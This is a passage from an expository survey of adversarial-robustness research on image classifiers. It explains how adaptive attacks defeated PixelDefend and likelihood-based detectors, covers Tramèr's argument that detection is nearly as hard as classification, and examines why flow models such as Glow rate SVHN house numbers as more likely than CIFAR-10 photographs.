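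$$\max_{X^{*}} \; p(X^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X^{*} - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

where X is the incoming image and ε_defend limits how far any value may move. If the limit is too small, the purifier can't undo the attack. If it is too large, the purifier can change what the image shows, and in the extreme it would turn every input into the single most likely image. Song and colleagues used 16 steps for CIFAR-10 and 32 for Fashion-MNIST.

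Nobody can solve this problem exactly for images of realistic size. The researchers tried L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimiser, from random starting points, but it usually made the likelihood worse. They instead used a greedy method called PixelDefend, which goes through the image row by row, and within each pixel through the three colours. For each colour value, it picks the level within the permitted range that has the highest probability under the PixelCNN, given the values already purified. If the incoming value is 120, for example, it chooses among the 33 levels from 104 to 136.

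The greedy method can miss the best image because the most probable level for one pixel may make later pixels less probable. It still raised the likelihood substantially, though not to the level of clean images. After purification, the rank test could barely distinguish DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images from ordinary ones. PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics processor, with an implementation that reused earlier calculations.

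### The claimed gains

The next table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 steps. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across the attacks tested. The main competing defence was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data.

| Classifier | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
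| Ordinary ResNet | 92 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on FGSM examples | 91 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on BIM examples | 87 | 52 | 32 | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend | 85 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 | 46 |
| FGSM training with adaptive PixelDefend | 90 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 80 | 70 |

The paper's main claim is that PixelDefend raised accuracy against the strongest attack from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 25 steps, accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. The lower figures are for the best competing defence, and the higher ones are for PixelDefend combined with adversarial training. PixelDefend alone achieved 46% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on Fashion-MNIST.

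The combination also used an "adaptive" version of PixelDefend, which leaves an image unchanged if its likelihood is already high. Song and colleagues used validation data to choose a cut-off that didn't reduce accuracy against the strongest attack. They acknowledged that this version therefore depended on the attacks.

A more serious limitation is that "strongest" refers only to the attacks in the table, all of which targeted the classifier alone. The attackers had the classifier's weights but ignored the purifier, PixelDefend. Song and colleagues also considered an attack on the whole system and gave three reasons why they thought it would be hard.

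They had tried such an attack by writing the purification out as one long differentiable computation, attaching the classifier and running BIM on the result. The combined network was so deep that its gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It took about ten hours to process 100 images. Their second reason was the failure of L-BFGS-B, which suggested that gradients are a poor guide to the PixelCNN's likelihood. Finally, they had trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately. The changes that make an image more likely should therefore have little to do with the changes that make the classifier wrong, so an attacker would struggle to find an image that is both likely and misclassified. They released their code and invited others to try.

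### An attacker who optimises the likelihood

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) pointed out that any attack gives only an upper limit on a defence's true accuracy, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. They called the difference between the true worst-case error and the measured error the defence's "obscurity" to that attack. A defence with high obscurity has many adversarial examples, but they are hard to find with the attack its designers used.

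They first tested detection, using a PixelCNN that averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. They set the threshold at 4.68, which wrongly flagged 1% of clean images. When the attacker used PGD with a budget of 8 steps and did not know about the detector, the threshold caught 99.7% of adversarial images. This confirmed what Song and colleagues had found about oblivious attackers.

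The adaptive attack needed only one more term in the objective. Let m(x)_j be the classifier's raw score for class j, and y the correct class. An ordinary attack minimises the margin

$$J(x) = m(x)_y - \max_{j \ne y} m(x)_j$$

which is negative when the classifier is wrong. Uesato and colleagues minimised

$$J(x) + \lambda\left(-\log p(x)\right)$$

instead, where λ sets the relative importance of fooling the classifier and satisfying the PixelCNN. They used the same PGD method and the same budget. With the threshold still at 4.68, the detector now caught 0% of the adversarial images. These images were typically more likely under the PixelCNN than the originals, so the attack had moved them in exactly the direction to which the test is blind.

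The size of the search space makes this less surprising. A budget of 8 steps in either direction allows up to 17 levels for each of the 3,072 values, or as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ images around a single original. A detector is secure only if every one of these images that fools the classifier has a low likelihood. Song and colleagues had examined only the images that a few attacks produced, and nothing in those attacks favored likely images. Other researchers later used the same kind of attack against flows that compute one likelihood per class.

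### A gradient-free attack on the purifier

For purification, Uesato and colleagues first built their own version of PixelDefend, which reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest oblivious attack, again with a budget of 8 steps. They agreed with Song and colleagues that computing gradients through the whole purification was impractical, so they estimated them without differentiation.

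Their method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), treats the purifier and classifier as one function f, which takes an image and returns the margin. It draws a vector v whose entries are randomly 1 or −1, shifts the image a small distance δ along v in both directions, and compares the results:

$$g = \frac{f(x + \delta v) - f(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

For small δ, the fraction is close to the slope of f along v, which is found by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of v and adding the results. Multiplying the fraction by v and averaging over many random draws of v leaves only the gradient, because the entries of v are independent and average to zero. The attack averages 8,192 such estimates, takes a step, moves the image back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats this up to 100 times.

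Accuracy fell from 75% to 10%. The attack took so much computation that the researchers could test it on only 100 images, which gives the 10% figure a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%. They also warned that exact values might vary because their purifier differed from the original. Neither caveat could account for a drop of 65 percentage points. They suspected that the true accuracy was even lower, because the computation required had kept them from finding some adversarial examples.

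Uesato and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network, which had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. The large gap for PixelDefend therefore came from a weakness in the earlier evaluation of that defence, rather than from SPSA being a stronger attack in general.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published the same year (2018), confirmed the result with a different attack. The attack runs the real purifier forwards but substitutes an easily differentiated approximation when it computes the gradient. At nearly the same budget, it reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with PixelDefend to 9%, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had claimed. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than adversarial training alone. This also undermines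 the 70% figure, which depended on combining the two.

### How the three reasons fared

The gradients did vanish, and Uesato and colleagues did not dispute this, but it was a mistake to infer that the system was hard to attack. An attacker can use an estimate of the gradient or a substitute for it instead of the exact gradient, and both worked.

The claim that gradients can't optimise the likelihood depended on how the PixelCNN represented pixel values. Song and colleagues' model output a separate probability for each of 256 levels. Uesato and colleagues used a version that describes each value with a mixture of smooth curves, so that neighbouring levels have related probabilities. Gradient descent then raised the likelihood easily, and they used it both to attack the detector and in their own faster version of the purifier.

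Training the PixelCNN separately from the classifier does not prevent an attacker from fooling both. If the direction that raises the likelihood is unrelated to the direction that fools the classifier, the two are nearly perpendicular in 3,072 dimensions. A small step in one direction then barely affects progress in the other, so a step along their sum makes progress on both. The attacker would struggle only if the two directions were opposed, and separate training gives no reason to expect that. The fall in detection from 99.7% to 0% shows that the attacker could achieve both aims at once.

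Purification survived these attacks as a research idea, and later versions replaced the PixelCNN with a diffusion model.

### Ten earlier detectors

Song and colleagues knew that other detectors had already failed in this way. Carlini and Wagner had tested ten detectors from seven recent papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They considered an oblivious attacker who doesn't know about the detector, an adaptive attacker who knows everything about it, and an attacker who knows how it works but doesn't have its trained parameters. For each detector, they designed a loss function that an image could minimise only by both fooling the classifier and escaping detection.

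In the table, "change" means the average Euclidean distance between the original and the adversarial image. Without any defence, it was 2.05 on MNIST. A dash means the researchers reported no separate test, usually because a simpler attack had made one unnecessary. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most to least variation.

| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
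|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial images | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | All attacks succeed; change rises to 2.26 |
| A second network trained on adversarial images | Catches 98% on MNIST | All attacks succeed; change rises to 2.31 |
| A network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false positives | Fails; change rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the pixels | Works on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Fails if the attack leaves later components alone |
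| A classifier restricted to the first components | – | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | Catches 62% on MNIST with 37% false positives | – |
| A statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Misses even a set of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Density in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Fails on MNIST; change rises to 3.81 |
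| Disagreement between randomised copies of the network | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeed; change on MNIST rises to 3.68 |
| Blurring the image first | Corrects 80% of weak attacks | Fails with no extra change |

The detector most similar to the PixelCNN test measures density in the classifier's last hidden layer. It estimates how close an image's features are to those of training images with the same predicted label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images had a higher estimated density than their originals, even though the attacker wasn't trying to affect the score. So whether adversarial images lie in low-density regions depends on where one measures density. Oblivious attacks lowered the density that the PixelCNN assigned to the pixels, but one can't infer from this how they affect the density of a classifier's features, which the attack is designed to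 push towards another class.

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner had to attack this detector deliberately. They penalised low density only until the adversarial image scored better than half of the training images. This technique suggests that flagging unusually high likelihoods would probably not have protected the PixelCNN test, since an attacker who can raise the likelihood can also stop when it reaches an ordinary value.

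The detector that randomises the network was the hardest to evade. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They traced this to a loss function that was badly scaled for gradient descent, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly secure, as PixelDefend did after its designers' ten-hour attack. They still considered randomisation the most promising of the ten approaches because it made the required change to CIFAR-10 images about five times larger, although people couldn't see even the larger change.

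They also warned against relying on MNIST. The detector based on principal components of the pixels worked there because the border of a digit image is almost always black, and typical attacks make it slightly lighter. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border alone, and CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border. Their recommendations for future work included testing every detector against an attacker who knows about it and reporting its detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

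### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Each of these attacks defeats a particular detector, which doesn't rule out a better one. Tramèr (2022) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that any robust detector can be turned into a robust but very slow classifier.

Consider a system D that either returns a label or rejects the input. Call it robust on an image x with correct label y, at distance ε, if it satisfies two conditions:

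- it accepts the unaltered image x and labels it y;
- for every input within ε of x, it either returns y or rejects.

The first condition excludes a system that is safe only because it rejects everything. We can build a classifier C from D. C first runs D on its input x̂ and returns D's label if there is one. If D rejects x̂, C searches all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that D accepts and returns D's label for that point. If there is no such point, C guesses.

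**Claim.** If D is robust on x at distance ε, then C correctly classifies every input within ε/2 of x.

**Proof.** Let x̂ be any input within ε/2 of x. If D accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If D rejects x̂, the search region contains at least one accepted point, namely x itself. The search might find a different accepted point x′, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

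so x′ is within ε of x as well. D accepts x′, and by the second condition its label must be y. In both cases C returns y. ∎

So if D is robust on 90% of images at a distance of 8/255, C is robust on at least 90% of them at 4/255. C is also at least as accurate as D on unaltered images. The argument works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr compares it to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

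A similar argument works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects an input whenever some point within ε/2 of it has a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε to an input that this detector accepts with the wrong label. The midpoint between x and that input is within ε/2 of both, so it must have the wrong label too, which contradicts the classifier's robustness on x. Unlike the first construction, this one may reject any unaltered image on which the classifier isn't robust.

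### What the published claims imply

The classifier C is useless in practice because it has to find an accepted point near x̂ in an enormous space, and there is no efficient way to search it. One could therefore object that C's existence proves little, since people recognise images despite small changes, so some robust classifier presumably exists anyway.

Tramèr answers that the proof supplies an explicit classifier that needs no more training data than the detector did. Nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by spending unlimited computation on each input. The evidence suggests that data is the limiting factor, because adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. This evidence is not conclusive, and he concedes that slow robust classifiers might be easier to build than fast ones. Until someone shows this,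 a claim of robust detection at ε deserves as much scepticism as a claim of robust classification at ε/2.

He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported only error rates, he estimated the share of images on which the detector was robust by subtracting the false positives, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56% at a Euclidean distance of 4. Even at a distance of 2, the best classifier known was only 10% accurate. Another detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier achieved 30%.

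Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had built, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. The other two detectors' claims were modest enough to pass the check, but passing doesn't show that the claims were right. For defences with a mathematical guarantee, the results fitted the theory well. The best guaranteed classifier covered 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and a guaranteed detector covered 37% at 8/255.

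The PixelCNN threshold was not among the 14, but the same calculation works for it. Against oblivious attackers, it missed 0.3% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Combined with a 92%-accurate classifier, it would give robust detection on about 91% of images at 8/255, which the reduction would turn into a classifier with about 91% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best result Tramèr could cite at that perturbation size, without extra training data, was 79%. This gap would have been a reason to doubt the detector before anyone had written the attack.

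Robust classification has improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests defences with a standard set of four strong attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% on clean images. PixelDefend had appeared to perform at about that level in Uesato and colleagues' tests before they used the gradient-free attack.

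Even with this progress, the boldest claims in Tramèr's survey remain implausible. Two CIFAR-10 detectors, one of them built on generative classifiers, were claimed to be robust on about 80% of images at perturbations of 20/255 and 26/255. Those claims imply that classifiers could reach the same accuracy at 10/255 and 13/255, which would beat the current record even though that record was set on smaller perturbations.

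Robustness may also have a ceiling. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same standard attacks. People also misclassified many of the adversarial images that this network got wrong, so some changes within the usual perturbation budget apparently alter what the picture shows. By Tramèr's argument, a detector with near-perfect robustness at twice that budget would imply a classifier that can recover the original labels of images that people misclassify.

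## Glow models that find house numbers more likely than their own training data

The attacks on PixelDefend and the PixelCNN threshold had to search for altered images that fooled the classifier and still had high likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a likelihood threshold can also fail on unaltered images. They trained generative models on photographs from CIFAR-10, and the models assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers from SVHN than to the photographs, including those in the training set. A detector that follows Bishop's rule and rejects inputs with low density would therefore accept most of the house numbers.

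### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar images

Most of the experiments use Glow, a normalizing flow that Diederik Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal introduced in 2018. It puts 1×1 convolutions between the coupling layers of Real NVP. Each convolution multiplies the channel values at every position by the same learned matrix, so the next coupling layer copies and transforms different mixtures of the channels. Because a flow computes p(x) exactly, a surprising likelihood can't come from a loose bound.

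The table gives average bits per dimension for two Glow models. Lower values mean more likely images.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Test images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from another collection | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| An image with one constant value | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

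The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 values, that comes to about 3,300 bits, a likelihood ratio of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ in favour of the house numbers. For Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension, or 882 bits over 784 values.

Both models gave random noise a very low likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model needed almost 16 bits per value to encode it, while a model with no knowledge of images would use 8. So the models do not assign high likelihood to everything unfamiliar, and a designer who tested a detector only on noise would conclude that it worked.

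Constant images were the most likely of all, as other researchers had already noticed in similar models. A plain grey image at 0.589 bits per dimension has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵, compared with about 10⁻³²⁰³ for a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Even the grey image's probability is so small that correcting the error would barely improve the maximum likelihood training objective.

### Which datasets and models show the reversal

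Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in several other pairs of datasets. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, assigned higher likelihood than ImageNet's to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

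The effect occurs in only one direction. A model trained on SVHN assigned lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and a model trained on MNIST likewise assigned lower likelihood to Fashion-MNIST than to MNIST. Testing only these directions would make likelihood look like a good detector.

The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, and SVHN again had the higher likelihood. The PixelCNN models pixel values as discrete, so the reversal can't be merely an artefact of treating them as continuous.

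Nalisnick and colleagues tracked the likelihoods that Glow assigned to CIFAR-10 and SVHN images while it trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN was more likely throughout, by a fairly constant margin, so stopping the training earlier would not have removed the gap.

They also trained five Glow models from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods, since averaging several classifiers can reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The gap hardly changed. Averaging likelihoods is a weak remedy because the average of five positive numbers is at least one fifth of the largest, so its logarithm can fall below the highest of the five log-likelihoods by at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Averaging could lower a house number's score by thousands of bits only if all five models assigned it a low likelihood.

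### Reports from other groups

Three other groups reported related failures at about the same time. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, also trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.075 for detecting SVHN by low likelihood, which means that a random SVHN image had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image about 92% of the time. Their variational autoencoders failed in only one direction. A model trained on MNIST detected Fashion-MNIST with an AUROC of 1.00, but one trained on Fashion-MNIST detected MNIST with an AUROC of only 0.423.

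Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, also tended to give SVHN house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC for detecting SVHN was 0.158. A threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers would also have flagged 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images.

Because the AUROC is so far below 0.5, reversing the rule to reject inputs with high likelihood would catch most house numbers, but it would miss other unfamiliar images. With the same Glow model, Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.938 for small ImageNet photographs and 1.00 for random noise. Both had lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10, so the reversed rule would accept nearly all of them.

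Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, compared many detectors on a wide range of datasets, though not SVHN. They chose each detector's threshold with one set of abnormal images and measured its accuracy on another, because a detector can look excellent on the type of abnormality used to tune it. Across 308 such experiments, thresholding the PixelCNN++ likelihood had a surprisingly low average accuracy, and in some settings it did worse than guessing. A much simpler method, which trains an autoencoder and rejects images that it reconstructs badly, was more accurate for every training dataset. Shafaei and colleagues suspected that PixelCNN++ estimates the likelihood reliably only near its training data.

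A later experiment suggests a more specific explanation for the house numbers. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel value with a mixture of smooth curves, so a pixel gets a high likelihood when the prediction is close to the true value and the curves are narrow. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) measured these two factors separately in a model trained on CIFAR-10. The model predicted SVHN pixels with smaller errors and narrower curves than CIFAR-10 pixels. The high likelihood therefore reflects accurate predictions, because the relationships the network learned between neighbouring pixels in photographs are even more useful for predicting pixels in house numbers.

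### The latent term and the volume term

By the change-of-variables formula, a flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent term, log p_Z(f(x)), and a volume term, the log-determinant of the Jacobian of f. Computing the two terms separately can show which one makes the likelihood higher for SVHN than for the training data.

Nalisnick and colleagues suspected the volume term because it grows as f becomes more sensitive to small changes in x, so training by maximum likelihood favours sensitivity. Researchers who want a network to generalise usually penalise large derivatives instead, because most small changes in an image are noise.

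The possible size of the volume term also increases with the number of pixels. If f never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, then for an input with D values

$$\log p(x) \le \max_z \log p_Z(z) + D\log L$$

If the latent distribution is a Gaussian with variance σ², the first part of the bound, the latent term, is −(D/2) log(2πσ²). Both parts are therefore proportional to D, and one can rise while the other falls as D grows. The researchers confirmed this on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, copying its two coordinates to make inputs with up to 100 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the latent term became more negative and the volume term more positive.

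The volume term at first seemed to explain why Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as a detector needs, but the volume term was so much higher that the total likelihood was also higher.

To test this explanation, Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image. Its coupling layers keep the shift but omit the scaling, so they move points without changing volumes. The 1×1 convolutions still change volumes, but by an amount that depends only on their weights. For images of height H and width W, with U_k as the matrix of the k-th convolution, the volume term becomes

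$$\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right| = HW\sum_k \log\left|\det U_k\right|$$

This model still assigned SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, so the volume term did not cause the reversal. Because that term cancels when two images are compared in this model, the whole difference had to come from the latent term. The network must have mapped house numbers closer to the centre of the Gaussian, on average, than the photographs it trained on.

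The volume term can thus account for the house numbers' higher likelihood, but their likelihood remains higher even when that term is held constant. Kingma and Dhariwal's published code restricts the scales in the coupling layers to values below 1, so those layers can only shrink volumes. Nalisnick and colleagues found that this restriction did not correct the likelihoods either.

### A second-order approximation

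The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Let p* be the training distribution, here CIFAR-10, and let q be the distribution of SVHN images. The reversal occurs when the average log-likelihood under q exceeds the average under p*. To approximate both averages, expand log p(x) around a point x₀, with g as its gradient there and H as its matrix of second derivatives:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^{T}(x-x_0) + \tfrac12 (x-x_0)^{T}H(x-x_0)$$

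Averaging this over each distribution and subtracting cancels the constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx g^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}_q[x]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x]\right) + \tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\left\{H\left(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*}\right)\right\}$$

Here Σ is the average of (x−x₀)(x−x₀)ᵀ under each distribution, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two distributions have the same mean and x₀ is that mean, the gradient term vanishes and each Σ is a covariance matrix.

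With a constant volume and a latent Gaussian of variance σ², the log-likelihood is −‖f(x)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. If f is close to linear near x₀ and J is its matrix of derivatives, then

$$H = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J^{T}J$$

Nalisnick and colleagues then treat both covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores the correlations between pixels. Only the diagonal of H matters in that case. Each of its entries for colour channel c equals −α_c²/σ², where α_c depends only on the weights of the 1×1 convolutions. The difference in average log-likelihood becomes

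$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\left(S_{q,c}-S_{p^*,c}\right)$$

where S is the sum of the pixel variances over all 1,024 positions in a channel. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the measured sums are as follows.

| Colour channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN minus CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 61.9 | −12.3 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 59.2 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 53.6 | 68.1 | −14.5 |

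Inserting them gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right) \ge 0$$

Training can change σ and the three α values, but these appear only as squares, so the expression cannot be negative. It is zero only in degenerate cases, such as an infinite latent variance. The sign is also the same for any other latent distribution with a concave log-density, such as a Laplace or logistic distribution.

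This argument doesn't cover latent distributions with several peaks. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) tested such distributions on models trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The distributions lowered the likelihood of SVHN, but had a limited effect on Glow.

### What the variances account for

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning it has roughly the same mean and a smaller spread. The difference in spread is modest. The standard deviation of a pixel, averaged over the channels, is about 58 of the 256 levels for SVHN and 64 for CIFAR-10.

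The formula is consistent with most of the earlier observations. Its sign doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so neither longer training nor using a set of five models should change the ranking. The effect should also occur in only one direction, because SVHN has the smaller variance whichever dataset the model trained on. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets the researchers compared. This fits the high likelihoods that an ImageNet model gave to SVHN and both CIFAR datasets, and the low likelihoods that Choi and colleagues found for ImageNet photographs under a CIFAR-10 model.

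If variance matters, reducing it should raise the likelihood of any image. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by moving every pixel value closer to 128, which makes a colour image greyer. For both SVHN and CIFAR-10, the greyer images had higher likelihoods than the originals. Moving every pixel value all the way to 128 produces the plain grey image that scored 0.589 bits per dimension.

The graying result also matters for security because an attacker can raise an image's likelihood by reducing its contrast, without access to the model. The adaptive attack of Uesato and colleagues used gradients to raise the likelihood. The attacker would still need the grayer image to fool the classifier.

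However, the experiment is ambiguous evidence for the role of variance. Reducing contrast also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes each pixel easier to predict from the ones around it, and the likelihood might rise for that reason instead.

### Gaps in the variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues call their approximation crude, and each of its assumptions is open to doubt. The means are only roughly equal. They differ by up to 38 levels at some positions, and the square of this largest difference is about twice the average gap between the variances. The expansion is accurate only near x₀, which here is the average image, and real images in both datasets lie far from it.

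The derivation simplifies f more than it appears to. In the constant-volume model, the shift in each coupling layer comes from a neural network that takes the rest of the image as input. The derivation ignores how this shift depends on the image and keeps only the convolutions. This leaves essentially a Gaussian density over uncorrelated pixels, whereas deep generative models are meant to represent more than that.

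The size of the gap also suggests that differences in single-pixel variance account for only a small part of the effect. Suppose we fit a Gaussian with independent pixels to CIFAR-10, using the channel variances in the table. If the two datasets had equal means, SVHN's smaller variances would raise its average log-likelihood by about 385 bits. This is only a rough comparison, but the actual gap for ordinary Glow was about 3,300 bits.

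The derivation doesn't cover ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies, or the PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, which showed the same reversal. Variance alone also poorly predicts how PixelCNN++ behaves. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on noise in which every value is randomly one of two extremes, so the variance is about as large as it can be. The AUROC was 0.442, slightly worse than guessing, whereas this noise should have been very easy to detect if low variance produced high likelihood.

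*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) tests the variance explanation. Its Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. Adding a very small amount of Gaussian noise to the SVHN images reversed the ranking, although it raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027. CIFAR-10's variance was 0.06262, so under the formula SVHN would still have had the higher likelihood.

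The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the tiny rise in pixel variance fits only if 0.0064 is the standard deviation, which is about 1.6 pixel levels out of 256. The argument holds either way, because adding 0.0064 to the variance of SVHN would still leave it below that of CIFAR-10.

Noise this weak has a large effect because no model can predict it from the surrounding pixels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 levels requires at least 2.8 bits per value on average, more than the 2.389 bits that Nalisnick and colleagues' model needed for a clean house number. The high likelihood of SVHN therefore seems to depend on smooth areas where each pixel closely resembles its neighbours. The derivation leaves out this resemblance because it uses diagonal covariance matrices.

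Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the networks capture low-level image statistics more than content. They did not claim to have found a defect in the models, and they left open whether the problem might be a basic limitation of likelihoods in high dimensions.

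## Is the model at fault, or is density the wrong measure?

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs, yet it never seems to generate a house number. Researchers have offered five explanations. In two, the model is at fault, because it either learns the wrong features or estimates the density badly where it has no data. In the other three, even a perfect model could rank images this way, because of the geometry of high-dimensional space, the low entropy of simple images, or the choice of coordinates. Better training might make Bishop's rule of rejecting low-density inputs work if the model is at fault, but not if density is the wrong measure.

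### Layers that predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that flows learn how nearby pixels relate to each other instead of what a picture shows. They examined the coupling layers of Real NVP, which use the copied pixels x₁ to transform the others, x₂:

$$y_2 = \left(x_2 + t(x_1)\right)\exp\left(s(x_1)\right)$$

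The outputs of s add directly to the log-likelihood, so training favours large ones. But a large s also magnifies x₂ + t(x₁), which moves the latent vector away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the latent term. This penalty stays small only where −t(x₁) is close to x₂, meaning that the network has predicted the changed pixels from the copied ones. Halving the prediction error allows exp(s) to double without lowering the latent term, which adds one bit to the log-likelihood for each value.

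In the usual arrangement, copied and changed pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern. Neighbouring pixels are similar in almost any picture, so the network can predict a changed pixel well from the copied pixels around it. A Real NVP trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains no digits, accurately predicted the pixels of MNIST digits. Its values of s were largest in areas of one colour, such as plain backgrounds, so images with large areas of this kind gain the most likelihood.

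Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism, which they call co-adaptation, when they replaced the checkerboard with masks that cover the top or bottom half of the image. The first layer of a three-layer model did badly at predicting the bottom half from the top half. The next two layers made almost perfect predictions, even for digits, where one half doesn't determine the other. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second had decoded it.

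They then trained a Real NVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN. It separated the two clearly, so the network can distinguish them, but ordinary training doesn't produce that separation. The effect didn't carry over to other images, as the same model assigned celebrity faces from CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

Making the two mechanisms harder to use gave mixed results. One change added a narrow bottleneck to the networks that compute s and t, preventing them from copying fine detail. With a bottleneck of 10 or 50 numbers, a model trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned much lower likelihood to MNIST than to clothing images. For a model trained on CelebA, the bottleneck narrowed the gap, but SVHN images remained slightly more likely than CelebA's faces.

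The largest improvement came from changing the input. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted a Real NVP to the 1,792 features it produced. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by low likelihood.

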